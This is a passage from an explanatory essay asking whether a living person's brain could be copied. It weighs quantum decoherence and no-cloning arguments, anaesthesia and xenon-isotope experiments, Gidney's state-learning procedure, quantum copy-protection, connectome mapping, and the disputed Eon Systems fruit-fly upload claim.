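Even if the longest of these estimates is right, the no-cloning theorem would keep very little of a mind from being copied. If a superposition in the woman's microtubules lasted a tenth of a second, Monday's scan might miss a tenth of a second of her life. It would miss more only if something carried the unknown state from one such moment to the next.

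Georgiev's defence is instead to shorten the conscious step to trillionths of a second. That removes most of the conflict with the microtubule estimates, but not all. One trillionth of a second is still ten times longer than Tegmark's decoherence time for the kink, and a hundred million times longer than his time for a firing neuron. The shorter step also creates a new difficulty, because a single spike lasts as long as a billion such steps. If each quantum state is gone after one step, whatever builds up over the billion steps and makes the neuron fire must survive decoherence, which makes it a classical record that the team can copy.

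### Surroundings with a memory

Tegmark's calculation treats every disturbance as independent of the ones before it. Real molecules don't behave quite like this, since a water molecule that has just pushed an ion one way is likely to keep pushing that way for a moment. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, works out what happens when the surroundings have a memory lasting a time τ_c. Coherence then falls away slowly at first, and the decoherence time becomes

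τ = √(τ_T × τ_c)

where τ_T is the time without memory. The formula applies when the memory is longer than τ_T. Dewan checked the square-root relationship with a computer simulation.

In the fluid inside neurons, the memory lasts only 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. The formula raises Tegmark's estimate from 10⁻²⁰ seconds to about 10⁻¹⁷, a thousand times longer but still far too short to matter. Dewan agrees that superpositions of firing neurons remain irrelevant.

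Dewan concludes that Tegmark's figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules is no longer an upper limit, because their surroundings may have a much longer memory than water. Dewan gives no new time, but the formula allows a rough estimate. A memory of a billionth of a second would lengthen the time to 10⁻¹¹ seconds. To reach a millisecond, the effect of each push on the surroundings would have to last 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. The extension therefore weakens Tegmark's argument as a proof, but it doesn't make a superposition that lasts as long as a spike much more likely.

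### The search for gravity's radiation

Orch OR also requires gravity to end the superposition, and physicists have tested a version of that idea deep underground. Lajos Diósi arrived at the same formula as Penrose for how long a superposition takes to collapse. Unlike Penrose's model, his describes the collapse in detail and predicts that charged particles will give off faint radiation during it.

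Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) describes how Catalina Curceanu, Diósi and colleagues looked for this radiation under 1,400 metres of rock at Gran Sasso in Italy. They monitored a germanium cylinder for two months and detected only leftover emissions from the apparatus. This rules out the most natural form of Diósi's model. Penrose's version makes no prediction about radiation, so the result does not rule it out.

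The team then calculated how many tubulin molecules would have to act together to collapse in a fortieth of a second. If the two positions of each nucleus are a nucleus's width apart, the answer is 10²³, a thousand times the roughly 10²⁰ in the whole brain. Hagan and colleagues had estimated that 10⁹ would be enough for a collapse in half a second at the same separation, so the two estimates differ by a factor of trillions. If the positions are three nanometres apart, about the size of a tubulin molecule, the number falls to 10¹², roughly as many as a thousand neurons contain.

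But a superposition with the larger separation is also easier to disturb. In Hagan and colleagues' formula, the decoherence time is inversely proportional to the separation. Going from a nucleus's width to three nanometres cuts their estimate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds by a factor of about a million, to less than a billionth of a second. A smaller separation makes the superposition less sensitive to the surrounding ions, but gravity then takes longer to collapse it. Curceanu's group hopes to develop other collapse models that might ease the problem. Even a model that solved it would leave definite, copyable states after each collapse.

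### A cancer drug and glowing tubulin

Other researchers have looked for signs that microtubules are involved in consciousness at all. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight male rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. They repeatedly exposed each rat to the anaesthetic isoflurane in a chamber and timed how long it took before the rat could no longer turn over when laid on its back. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

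After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose this reflex (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight rats were slower. Leaving out eight outlying sessions lowered the interval to 13 to 43 seconds. The researchers conclude that isoflurane causes unconsciousness at least partly by binding to microtubules, and point out that quantum theories of microtubules predict this.

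The result is hard to interpret because every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the delay might come from growing used to the anaesthetic. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 seconds. But in four other rats that never received the drug, the average time rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions. After a break of 41 days, it rose by a further 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats. These four rats followed a different schedule, so this doesn't prove that tolerance explains the whole delay. A control group given only dummy injections on the same schedule as the treated rats would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

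Even if the effect is real, it may not depend on superposition. Microtubules also carry supplies along neurons, so a drug that stiffens them could change a rat's response to an anaesthetic in several other ways. The team copying the woman might have to record the condition of her microtubules, but that is classical information.

Evidence for quantum behaviour in microtubules comes from the light they emit. Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks of tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin, show superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster together than they would separately. Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti (2025), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, find the result astonishing because this light takes billionths of a second to appear, while Tegmark's figure for how long coherence lasts in microtubules is under 10⁻¹³ seconds. They say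 it isn't easy to explain how coherence could survive for so long.

Tegmark's kink shifts hundreds of charges by tens of nanometres, whereas in superradiance the molecules share a single packet of energy and stay where they are. Babcock's result is therefore a good reason not to apply the figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds to every quantum process in a microtubule. Khan and colleagues add that anaesthetics dampen these optical effects. But a billionth of a second is still a million times shorter than a spike, and all plants, animals and fungi have microtubules, so the glow can't be a sign of a mind. The shared excitations would prevent copying only if they held information about the woman that her classical structure does not, and no one has shown that they do.

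### Xenon and the mice

The most striking experiment used xenon, a gas that works as an anaesthetic although it hardly reacts with anything. Its isotopes have the same electrons and nearly the same chemistry, but some have a nuclear spin, which makes the nucleus behave like a tiny magnet, and others have none. In 2018 Li and colleagues gave four isotopes to 80 mice, 20 for each isotope, and looked for the dose at which half of the mice could no longer turn over within ten seconds. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, list the results:

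| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Effective dose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70 ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72 ± 5 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99 ± 5 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105 ± 7 |

The required dose was about 45 per cent larger for the isotopes with spin. Neighbouring isotopes differ in mass by less than one per cent, which can hardly explain the larger dose.

Doses of around 100 per cent would leave the mice no oxygen. Wang and Ozturk (2026) explain in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* that the mice were also breathing 0.5 per cent isoflurane. They give the effective doses of xenon alongside isoflurane as 15 per cent for the isotopes without spin and 22 per cent for those with it. These figures agree with the larger ones if the larger ones are estimates for xenon alone and isoflurane supplied nearly four fifths of the effect. If so, the experiment measured a change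 in a small contribution from xenon, and an interaction between the two gases could complicate the result.

Neven and colleagues suggest that a nucleus with spin joins superpositions in the brain, enlarges them and so counteracts the anaesthetic. According to the Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness*, Koch and his collaborators think a larger spin might create larger superpositions. Results in mice don't clearly support this. Xenon-131 has the larger spin, but it was no weaker as an anaesthetic than xenon-129, and the small difference between them is within the margin of error.

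Smith and colleagues offer a chemical explanation in which a reaction at a receptor in the brain creates two electrons with entangled spins, and the spin of a nearby xenon nucleus changes how often the electrons recombine. Many biologists suspect that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through a similar mechanism. The team's model reproduces the potencies of both isotopes to within experimental error for some values of the interaction's strength, the reaction's speed and the time the electrons stay coherent. This is a modest success because the team could adjust these quantities to match only two ratios, although separate calculations gave a plausible range for one of them. The electron pairs in their main example react within about 20 billionths of a second, so the model doesn't require a lasting quantum state.

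Wang and Ozturk object that nobody has found such electron pairs in the places where anaesthetics act. In birds, light creates the pairs, but the inside of a mammal's brain is dark. Their own proposal relies on most biological molecules being chiral, meaning they come in a left-handed or right-handed form. Such molecules let electrons with one direction of spin through more easily than electrons with the other. Wang and Ozturk suggest that this also affects xenon nuclei, because their spins interact with those of electrons. Nuclei pointing one way would more easily enter the site where xenon acts than nuclei pointing the other way, which would change how much xenon collects there. This requires the direction of each spin to last a while but needs no lasting superposition, so warmth is less of a problem. As a simple test, they propose checking whether oils or membranes made of chiral molecules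 absorb different amounts of each isotope.

All of this depends on the original result being right. Neven and colleagues point out that two out of three biomedical experiments can't be reproduced, and they planned to repeat this one with fruit flies and with organoids, small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue. They intended to measure the pressure at which each isotope stops the flies moving, using enough flies for reliable statistics. The Allen Institute says the work in flies and human brain cells is under way. In May 2026 Wang and Ozturk still called reproducibility critical to every interpretation, including theirs.

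If the replications succeed, they will show that a nuclear spin can change the strength of a drug. That would matter for pharmacology and give quantum theories of consciousness something to explain. But the woman's brain contains no xenon until she breathes it, and which isotope she breathes is a classical fact that the team could include in their model of her brain, like any other property of a drug. A change in the dose that makes mice fall over does not show that her own memories or decisions depend on unknown quantum states, which the experiment would have to show to threaten copying.

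### Counting collisions instead of seconds

Estimates of how long a superposition lasts in a microtubule run from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, argues that these estimates use the wrong unit. A decoherence time describes a superposition left to itself, while anything in a brain interacts with its surroundings repeatedly. Some kinds of noise also keep weakening a superposition without ever ending it, so its estimated lifetime depends on how small a remnant the researcher is willing to ignore.

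Kopel instead counts how many interactions a quantum system can undergo before it can no longer stay entangled with anything else. After that many interactions, the process has the same effect as measuring the system and preparing a new one from the result. This is a good boundary for questions about copying because a measurement result is classical information, which can be copied.

To calculate how long a quantum state lasts, a theorist has to specify how the system interacts with its surroundings, which part of the surroundings it meets, how strong each interaction is and how many there are per second. In the simplest case Kopel tabulates, each interaction damps the state by one part in a thousand, and the state of a system surrounded by nuclear spins lasts 1,762 rounds of interaction. If the rounds came as often as collisions with a sodium ion, about 10¹⁴ a second, the state would last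 18 trillionths of a second.

Superpositions of firing neurons still don't last long enough to matter when measured in rounds instead of seconds. A single collision that reveals which side of the membrane an ion is on uses up nearly all of the budget. Counting rounds is more useful for systems that interact weakly with their surroundings, where a single figure in seconds can rest on a lot of guesswork. Kopel's exact results are for a single qubit in a model, and Kopel doesn't claim that brains contain such a system.

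### Phosphorus spins that might last a day

The physicist Matthew Fisher avoided most of the dispute over microtubules by choosing a different carrier, the nuclear spin of phosphorus. The electric forces that ruin a superposition of ions hardly affect it. Geraci, Viirre and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics and the quantum brain*, describe how his proposal works:

1. An enzyme splits a molecule called pyrophosphate into two phosphates, whose phosphorus spins are entangled.
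2. Each phosphate joins a Posner molecule, a tiny symmetrical cluster of nine calcium ions and six phosphates that shields the spins.
3. The two clusters travel into different neurons.
4. When such clusters bind to others and dissolve, they release calcium in both neurons at about the same time.
5. The calcium affects the release of neurotransmitter, so the two neurons tend to fire together.

Fisher estimated that the spins would stay coherent for about a second in water and about 10⁵ seconds, or 28 hours, in a Posner molecule. Kopel notes that later calculations support the order of magnitude. But these figures describe how well the spins would store information. Kopel points out that Fisher did not specify in the same detail how Posner molecules process it or how often they interact, so nobody can yet say how many rounds of useful processing the spins would survive.

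The tests so far are discouraging but not decisive. One version of the theory predicted that different calcium isotopes would have different effects on anaesthesia, but Chen and colleagues found no such difference. Geraci and colleagues accept that this counts against that version but argue that quantum effects might still occur briefly under narrower conditions. They support the general idea with evidence that lithium isotopes change the size of calcium phosphate granules in the mitochondria of brain tissue. Chemists have made Posner clusters in the laboratory, but no one has directly detected them in neural tissue.

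Fisher's proposal would matter more than any of the others for the woman and her copy. If Fisher is right, her brain on Monday could contain entangled spins that a scanner could not read without disturbing them, and some might still be influencing her neurons on Tuesday morning. A copy made from the scan would lack those spins, so some of its neurons might not fire together when hers did.

Her childhood memories, however, have lasted for decades. Cells keep long-term information by copying it or by replacing worn parts one at a time, as they do with DNA and synapses. But a brain, like the team, cannot copy an unknown quantum state. To keep a memory in phosphorus spins for thirty years, it would have to pass the state from one short-lived cluster to another about nine thousand times, with almost no loss at each step or some way of correcting the errors. Nobody has found a mechanism in neurons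 that does this.

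## Could a quantum mind be copied anyway?

Suppose, though, that neurons could keep an unknown quantum state for years, and that the woman's character depended on it. Gidney argued in 2016 that the no-cloning theorem still would not rule out copying her, because brains have to interact with the world.

He says a quantum detail can hardly define who she is if it never influences anything she does. If it does influence what she does, it must eventually affect something outside itself, such as whether a neuron fires, and a copier can learn about it by waiting for those effects and recording them.

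D'Ariano and Faggin could reject the first step, because they think her experience is a quantum state whether or not it changes her behaviour. Gidney's argument is aimed at people who think quantum details matter because they affect a person's behaviour.

### How the copying would work

His procedure for a brain with *n* important qubits runs as follows:

1. The team scans the brain and moves the *n* qubits into a quantum computer, which simulates the brain from then on.
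2. On an ordinary computer, they keep an estimate of the qubits' state. It starts from complete ignorance.
3. Whenever the simulated brain performs an operation on the qubits, the team applies the same operation to the estimate. Whenever it measures a qubit, they update the estimate to fit the result.
4. They let the simulated brain get on with its life until the estimate has narrowed to practically one state.
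5. They use the estimate as a blueprint and prepare as many copies as they like.

In a follow-up post, *Eve's Quantum Clone Computer* (2016), Gidney explains why this doesn't break the theorem. The team finds out what the state has become, and anyone can prepare a known state, so the team never copies an unknown one.

Suppose only one qubit matters, and it starts as (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The simulated brain flips the sign, which gives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and the team still knows nothing about it. Then the brain measures the qubit and gets 0. The qubit is now |0⟩, the team has seen the result, and they can set a thousand other qubits to |0⟩. They will never recover the original superposition, but the woman has lost it too. The measurement was part of how her brain worked, so it would have happened without the simulation as well.

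A hidden qubit would more often act indirectly. Suppose that, at each opportunity, a neuron fires with a probability of 63 per cent if the qubit is 1 and 37 per cent if it is 0, as in one of Gidney's simulations. Each firing multiplies the odds that the qubit is 1 by 1.7, and each failure to fire divides them by 1.7. Say the true state gives odds of 4 to 1, while the team starts with even odds. Once the neuron has fired nine more times than it has failed, the true odds are about 470 to 1 (99.8 per cent) and the team's are 118 to 1 (99.2 per cent), so the bad starting guess hardly matters. On average, it takes 34 opportunities for either firings or failures to lead by nine.

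Mathematicians have proved that this is typical. In *Purification of quantum trajectories*, Maassen and Kümmerer considered repeated measurements of a system when no new information flows in and the observer sees everything that leaks out. They found that either the observer ends up knowing the state completely, or the system ends up in a "dark subspace", a set of states that the measurements can never distinguish. In *The rate of purification of quantum trajectories*, Bompais, Amini and colleagues (2026) showed that if there are no dark subspaces, an estimate that starts from a wrong guess approaches the true state exponentially fast on average, provided the guess doesn't rule out anything that might be true.

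### Moving the original

The procedure isn't non-destructive copying in the ordinary sense, because the first step takes the quantum state out of the woman's brain. She would not go home on Monday. Once the estimate converged, the team could prepare the state again and put it back in her head, but she would have spent the time in between inside a computer.

They couldn't avoid this by leaving the qubits in place and recording what she does. The proofs require an observer who sees all the information that leaks out of the qubits, and in a living brain nearly all of it leaks into the random motion of molecules. According to Bompais and colleagues, an estimate based on incomplete results typically never settles on a single state.

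Kycia (2021), in *Information and brain*, considered what would happen if a machine tried to copy a brain that stored classical data, quantum data or both. If the data are classical, the machine copies them without harm, and the original and the copy run independently. If they are quantum, the machine can only transfer them, so just one fully working brain exists at any moment. If the brain holds both kinds, the machine copies the classical part and moves the quantum part. This alters the person left behind, and if the quantum part is essential to consciousness, she might become a philosophical zombie, a being that functions like a person but feels nothing. Kycia thinks the classical case is the most probable.

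He adds that the team might measure the quantum data, build the copy and then reset the original, in which case quantum brains would behave like classical ones. He treats this as a matter of technology, but resetting an unknown state is impossible, because one measurement doesn't reveal enough to restore the state it has changed. Gidney's waiting period supplies the missing information, but only about the later state.

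Kycia also infers that quantum data can't be destroyed, and that something like a soul might therefore survive in the surroundings after death. He relies on a theorem that nobody can delete an unknown quantum state without leaving a trace of it elsewhere. But the classical laws of motion also preserve every detail in principle, even those of a burnt letter, so the theorem is no reason to expect a quantum brain to outlast a classical one.

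### When waiting doesn't work

Gidney names several cases in which his procedure would fail. The simplest involves a detail the brain hasn't used yet. If the neuron fired half of the time whatever the qubit's state, the team would learn nothing about the qubit. He suggests that anything still unmeasured after a month probably doesn't affect who you are very much. That seems hasty, because a detail might matter only when someone is bereaved or has to choose between two jobs. He also points out that no general method can determine whether a program will ever use a particular qubit, so the team couldn't always be sure they had finished.

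The size of the estimate is another problem. For *n* qubits, it is a table with 2^*n* rows and 2^*n* columns, so 40 qubits would require about 10²⁴ numbers, more than any computer could store. But D'Ariano and Faggin's conscious buffer of about a dozen qubits would require only about 17 million, which a laptop can handle. If they are right about the size, their theory is unusually vulnerable to Gidney's method.

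Learning the state of a large system can also take far too long. Gullans and Huse (2019), in *Dynamical purification phase transitions induced by quantum measurements*, simulated lines of qubits that interact at random, with a fixed chance of measuring each qubit at every step. When that chance was above about 16 per cent, an observer who saw all the results soon knew the state. Below that, the time needed grew exponentially with the number of qubits, because the interactions hid information in correlations among many qubits, much as error correction does.

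This is a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't refute Gidney's argument. Ippoliti and Khemani (2023) found in *Learnability transitions in monitored quantum dynamics via eavesdropper's classical shadows* that the information that survives in the qubits is the information an eavesdropper can't easily learn from the measurement results. If those results barely depend on the hidden state, the person's behaviour barely depends on it either.

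Entanglement with the outside world is the only obstacle that would remain even with unlimited computing power and time. If a qubit in the brain is fully entangled with one somewhere else, no copy of it can be equally entangled with the same partner. Entanglement that the brain already has when it enters the computer is only a temporary obstacle, because the measurements gradually use it up. The estimate fails to converge only if the brain keeps acquiring more. Gidney imagines brains that swap thousands of entangled pairs whenever two people meet and later compare measurements to check each other's identity, a check that a copy would fail.

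A steady supply of unknown quantum states from outside, such as Aaronson's freebits, would also prevent copying. But the team controls what reaches a simulated brain, so they could give it only states they had prepared themselves. They could then copy the simulated woman, although on Aaronson's view she would have lost something that the woman who walked in on Monday had.

### Software that nobody can copy

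Gidney assumes that using a quantum detail gradually reveals it. Cryptographers have tried to design an exception. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) asked whether a software company could sell a program as a quantum state that the buyer can run on any input but can't turn into two working programs. For example, the buyer of a program that checks passwords could test any guess, but could not find the password or make a second checker.

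Reading the program's answer is a measurement, but it need not damage the state much. By the gentle measurement lemma, if a measurement of a state gives a particular result with probability 1 − ε, someone can carry it out and then recover a state close to the original. The probability of any later test result would differ by at most √ε between the two states.

For example, a photon polarised one degree from vertical passes through upright polarised sunglasses with probability 0.9997, so ε, the chance that it is blocked, is 0.0003. If it passes, it is then polarised exactly vertically. The probability of any result in a later test would differ by at most about 0.017, the square root of 0.0003, from what it would have been for the photon in its original state.

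A well-designed program gives each answer with near certainty. The user runs it, measures only the answer, which does almost no damage to the state, and then runs the steps backwards to restore it. Someone who knew the state could have predicted the answer, but the user didn't know the state, so they still learn one answer. The neuron in the earlier example is different because its firing was uncertain, and every result pushed the hidden qubit towards 0 or 1.

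Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, showed how a program that can be run but not copied could work. It comes with two sealed boxes and a quantum token that can produce a signature for 0 or for 1, but never both. Given an input and a signature for 0, one box returns a random-looking mask. Given the same input and a signature for 1, the other returns the answer scrambled with that mask. The user feeds in the signatures as superpositions, without reading them, and so can use both boxes repeatedly. A pirate with two working programs could extract a signature for 0 from one and a signature for 1 from the other, which the token makes impossible.

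Copy protection fails if a pirate can work out the whole program from a reasonable number of inputs and outputs, because they can then write a new one. A pirate with unlimited computing power could also search all possible states until they found one that worked. So copy protection always relies on some problem being too hard to compute. Gidney reached the same conclusion about his own procedure, and his copier would also defeat these programs if run on a big enough computer.

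The 2020 proof treats the boxes as perfectly sealed, but real code is not. Ananth and La Placa had already shown, under standard assumptions, that some contrived programs can't be protected even though nobody can learn them from their answers. Later work has focused on particular kinds of program. Ananth, Behera and colleagues showed how to protect several kinds in *Copy-Protection from Unclonable Puncturable Obfuscation, Revisited* (2025), including cryptographic programs that can be altered to fail on one chosen input and work on all the others. Their proof assumes that one well-studied problem is hard and that a strong method of scrambling code exists. *More is Less* (2026) extends protection to cases where pirates start with several legitimate copies, but its proof again uses idealised boxes.

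### Could a brain work like this?

In his 2016 talk, Aaronson speculated that we might all be "quantumly copy-protected software". A person does meet one condition for such protection, because she is not easy to learn from her answers. Her friends can know her for decades and still be unable to predict everything she would do.

The other conditions are much harder to meet. Copy-protected programs can be reused because their answers are nearly certain, while a synapse often fails to release its transmitter when a signal arrives. The programs also need scrambled code that a pirate can run but not understand. The team can't yet read all the chemistry of a neuron, but nothing suggests that it is scrambled. The seller knows the program and prepares a state to match it, whereas no step in the growth of a brain is known to do anything similar.

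Even Fisher's phosphorus spins, the most durable carrier anyone has proposed, would not work this way. The clusters that hold them affect neurons by dissolving, so the brain uses up each one. The entangled pairs form inside the brain, and if they all start in the same state, they do not supply unknown states. A team that moved the whole brain into a computer would have both halves of every pair.

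It is also hard to see why evolution would have protected brains against copying. Software companies use copy protection because people pirate software, but no animal has ever had a rival that could copy its brain.

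## Can a living brain be read in enough detail without destroying it?

Suppose that nothing prevents copying the woman's brain, and that everything important about it is classical. The team still needs an instrument that can read her brain on Monday without harming her. Neuroscientists can already map nearly every connection in a small brain, but they have to kill the animal first.

### How researchers map a brain

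Neuroscientists call a map of neurons and the connections between them a connectome. The usual way to make one, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, runs as follows:

1. Technicians pump a chemical fixative through the brain as they kill the animal. It locks the tissue in place.
2. They remove the brain and stain it, typically with osmium or another heavy metal, so that the membranes around cells show up.
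3. They cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, or shave the surface away layer by layer.
4. An electron microscope photographs every slice or freshly exposed surface.
5. Software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron from one to the next.
6. People check the result, rejoining neurons that the software has broken and separating those it has merged.

The fixative alone is fatal, because it stops the chemistry that keeps cells alive. Slicing is also hard to avoid, because electrons work well only for samples up to about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick, according to calculations in *Relative merits and limiting factors for x-ray and electron microscopy* (2020). In thicker samples, scattered electrons fog the image.

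The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the two sides of a synapse are 20 to 30 nanometres apart. Researchers therefore want voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres across. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices 20 nanometres thick, and a single tracing error can assign its far end to the wrong cell.

### A zettabyte of pictures

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels and the whole brain 1.2 × 10²¹. Storing each voxel's shade of grey in one byte would take 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which doubles the figure, and cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for the world's total storage capacity in 2025.

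Existing compression methods shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. That would reduce the data for the woman's brain to about 10 exabytes, or 10 million of those drives, which a few large data centres could hold.

Time is a bigger problem. The fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, image about 200 million voxels a second in continuous use. At that rate, one microscope would need 190,000 years to image a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues quote an estimate that 30,000 microscopes could do it in a decade.

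Then somebody has to check the tracing. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a whole brain would take roughly 300 billion person-hours at that rate, or about 37 hours of work from everyone alive. Software is quickly reducing this work. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Google's tracing program PATHFINDER can check 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. A human brain would still take 18 billion hours at that speed, but many machines can share the work.

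These are problems of money and organisation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* uses budget thresholds of $100 billion for a human connectome and $1 billion for a mouse connectome. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for a worm in the 1980s to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

### From a worm to a speck of human cortex

| Tissue | Year | Neurons | Checked by people |
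|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | about 300 | all, traced by hand |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | all |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | all |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | about 2 per cent |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | 104 cells at first release |

The worm's map combined pieces from several animals. The female fly's came from a single brain with more than 50 million synapses, and checking it took 33 person-years. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The neck connecting them is intact, so researchers can follow a signal from the brain down towards the legs. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes the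 male fly's map as the largest whole-brain connectome to date. A Harvard-led team published another map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in June 2026 (Scientific Frontline, *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped*, 2026).

The step from a fly to a mammal is much larger than the step from a worm to a fly. Software detected 523 million synapses in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which is only 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. The human sample, about a millionth of a brain, filled 1.4 petabytes. It is the nearest anyone has come to mapping part of a living person's brain at this level of detail, but surgeons had permanently removed the tissue during an operation for epilepsy.

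### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

On 8 March 2026, the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems said on social media that the company had used the connectome of a fly's brain to control a simulated body (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). In the company's video, a virtual fly walks around a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and eats a piece of banana.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The brain was an existing model by the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues, in which each of about 140,000 neurons adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant used for the whole brain. The body was an existing physics simulation with 87 joints.

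The program ran in a loop that repeated every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activated the matching sensory neurons, the brain model calculated the resulting activity, and a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain steered the body. Software that engineers had trained to imitate real flies turned those commands into steps. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. The simulation largely left out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and the company wrote that the result did not prove that a brain's structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

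Andregg also said that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". This figure appears to come from the original tests of Shiu's model, which had no body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91 per cent of 164 predictions right, mostly about the circuits for feeding and grooming. The figure does not measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon, complained that the company had ignored his advice not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* The fullest criticism is Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, which argues that the brain model only switches ready-made movements on and off. The body's software smooths out the signals it receives, so even random ones could make the body look like a fly behaving normally.

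*The digital sphinx* tested this idea with a different animal. It connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the software between them until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring is very unlikely to contain instructions for walking. A simulated fly's walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain model connected to it is correct.

A better test would examine the model's internal activity. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model reproduces the compass-like activity that tracks which way a living fly is facing. Carboncopies adds that an upload should carry the memories of a particular individual. Eon's fly could not, because its wiring came from one insect, its body from a scan of another, and its visual system from a general template.

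Shiu's model, built from a wiring map with one adjustable number, predicted which neurons a real fly needs for feeding. This is good evidence that wiring holds much of what matters for an insect's inborn behaviour, but the woman's childhood memories are a harder case.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and how big it is, but reveal little about the receptors on the receiving side, the types of channel in the membrane or the neurotransmitter in use, all of which affect how strongly one neuron influences another. Shiu's team had to rely on software that predicts from the images whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. Their model also omitted gap junctions, which are channels about two nanometres wide that directly connect neurons.

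Other signals don't follow the wiring. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond, and hundreds of neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins, spread between cells and can act for much longer than a spike lasts. A fly therefore responds differently to sugar when it has just eaten, even though its connectome is the same.

A connectome also contains no record of the brain's activity at the moment of death. This is probably a smaller loss, as recoveries from near-drowning in cold water suggest.

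Researchers can recover some of the missing chemistry from dead tissue. In expansion microscopy, they soak a slice of brain in a gel that swells and enlarges the tissue, in some cases more than 40-fold, until an ordinary light microscope can show the details. They can then attach coloured labels to chosen proteins. LICONN, a method that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, labels excitatory and inhibitory synapses in this way and also reveals gap junctions. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre with LICONN takes six and a half hours, although faster microscopes could shorten this.

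Nobody yet knows which of these details a copy would need. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest finding out in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can record the activity of a large part of the brain before they map it. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm.

### Jones's argument about molecules

The physicist Richard Jones doubts that a wiring map with extra labels would be enough. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he argues that computer chips have a clean digital abstraction layer only because engineers designed them that way, and he sees no reason to expect one in the brain, which nobody designed. Signals in a brain also keep altering the hardware, because a synapse's activity changes its strength.

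Jones thinks brains compute with molecules. A channel protein changes shape when the voltage across the membrane changes. Other proteins change shape to release neurotransmitter or to detect it, and long chains of such changes strengthen a synapse when someone learns something. A single protein can act as a logic gate if it makes its product only when certain chemicals are attached to it. An amoeba, which has no neurons, finds food with such molecular circuits. Jones concludes that a faithful simulation of a brain would have to work at the scale of molecules, which is far beyond any computer he can foresee.

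A human brain contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, most of them water. Storing one byte for each would take nearly 30,000 times as much space as the uncompressed images for a connectome.

But Jones's argument from design is too strong. Nobody designed DNA either, yet it carries a digital message, so evolution can produce a digital layer when accuracy is an advantage. Even if the brain computes with molecules, the team wouldn't necessarily have to track every one. If a synapse responds in proportion to the number of its open channels, counting them might be enough.

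Jones also makes a more speculative argument. Molecules in a cell move at random partly because of van der Waals forces, weak attractions that arise from quantum fluctuations. He tentatively suggests that Aaronson's freebits could affect the brain through these forces, in which case uploading would be impossible in principle. However, physicists can calculate the odds for ordinary quantum fluctuations, so a copy could imitate them unless there is some separate source of freebits.

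### Seeing through the skull

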